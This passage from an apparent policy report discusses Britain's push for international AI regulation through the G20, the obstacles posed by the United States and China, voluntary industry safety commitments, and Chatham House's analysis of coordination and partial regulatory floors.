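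Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). That may help to avoid conflicting rules, but it also means other countries will not have a British law to learn from while they negotiate. Burnham has until November 2027, when he will host the G20 summit in Manchester, though Barker thinks his timetable could change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

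The United States is the most immediate obstacle. In September 2026 a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI. President Trump has since rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

His administration prefers voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan at the end of September that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The plan overlaps with what Burnham wants, so American companies might accept parts of the Compact even if their government opposed a new body to enforce it. But the plan does not cover Chinese developers, and a company could abandon it under pressure from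 a competitor.

In a March report, the London think tank Chatham House (2026) judges coordination close to impossible under present conditions. It advises governments and companies to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and to plan how they would build global coordination afterwards. That is sensible, but Somin expects limits on central power to fail in crises. Governments that follow the advice should write the enforcer's limits and expiry date before a crisis, because frightened people are unlikely to insist on them later.

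By 4 December the British plan was still at an early stage. Citing Politico, the Greek news site Enikos reported in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) that Britain would first seek consensus on technical standards and that it faced American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within its own government. Burnham is following the example of Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

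Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The dangers of advanced AI are not spread equally across jurisdictions, and a floor would hardly reduce the total risk if nearly all of it came from two countries the floor didn't cover. In the model, where all 20 jurisdictions are equally dangerous, a floor that covered only 18 would still cut the total risk from 19% to about 5%.
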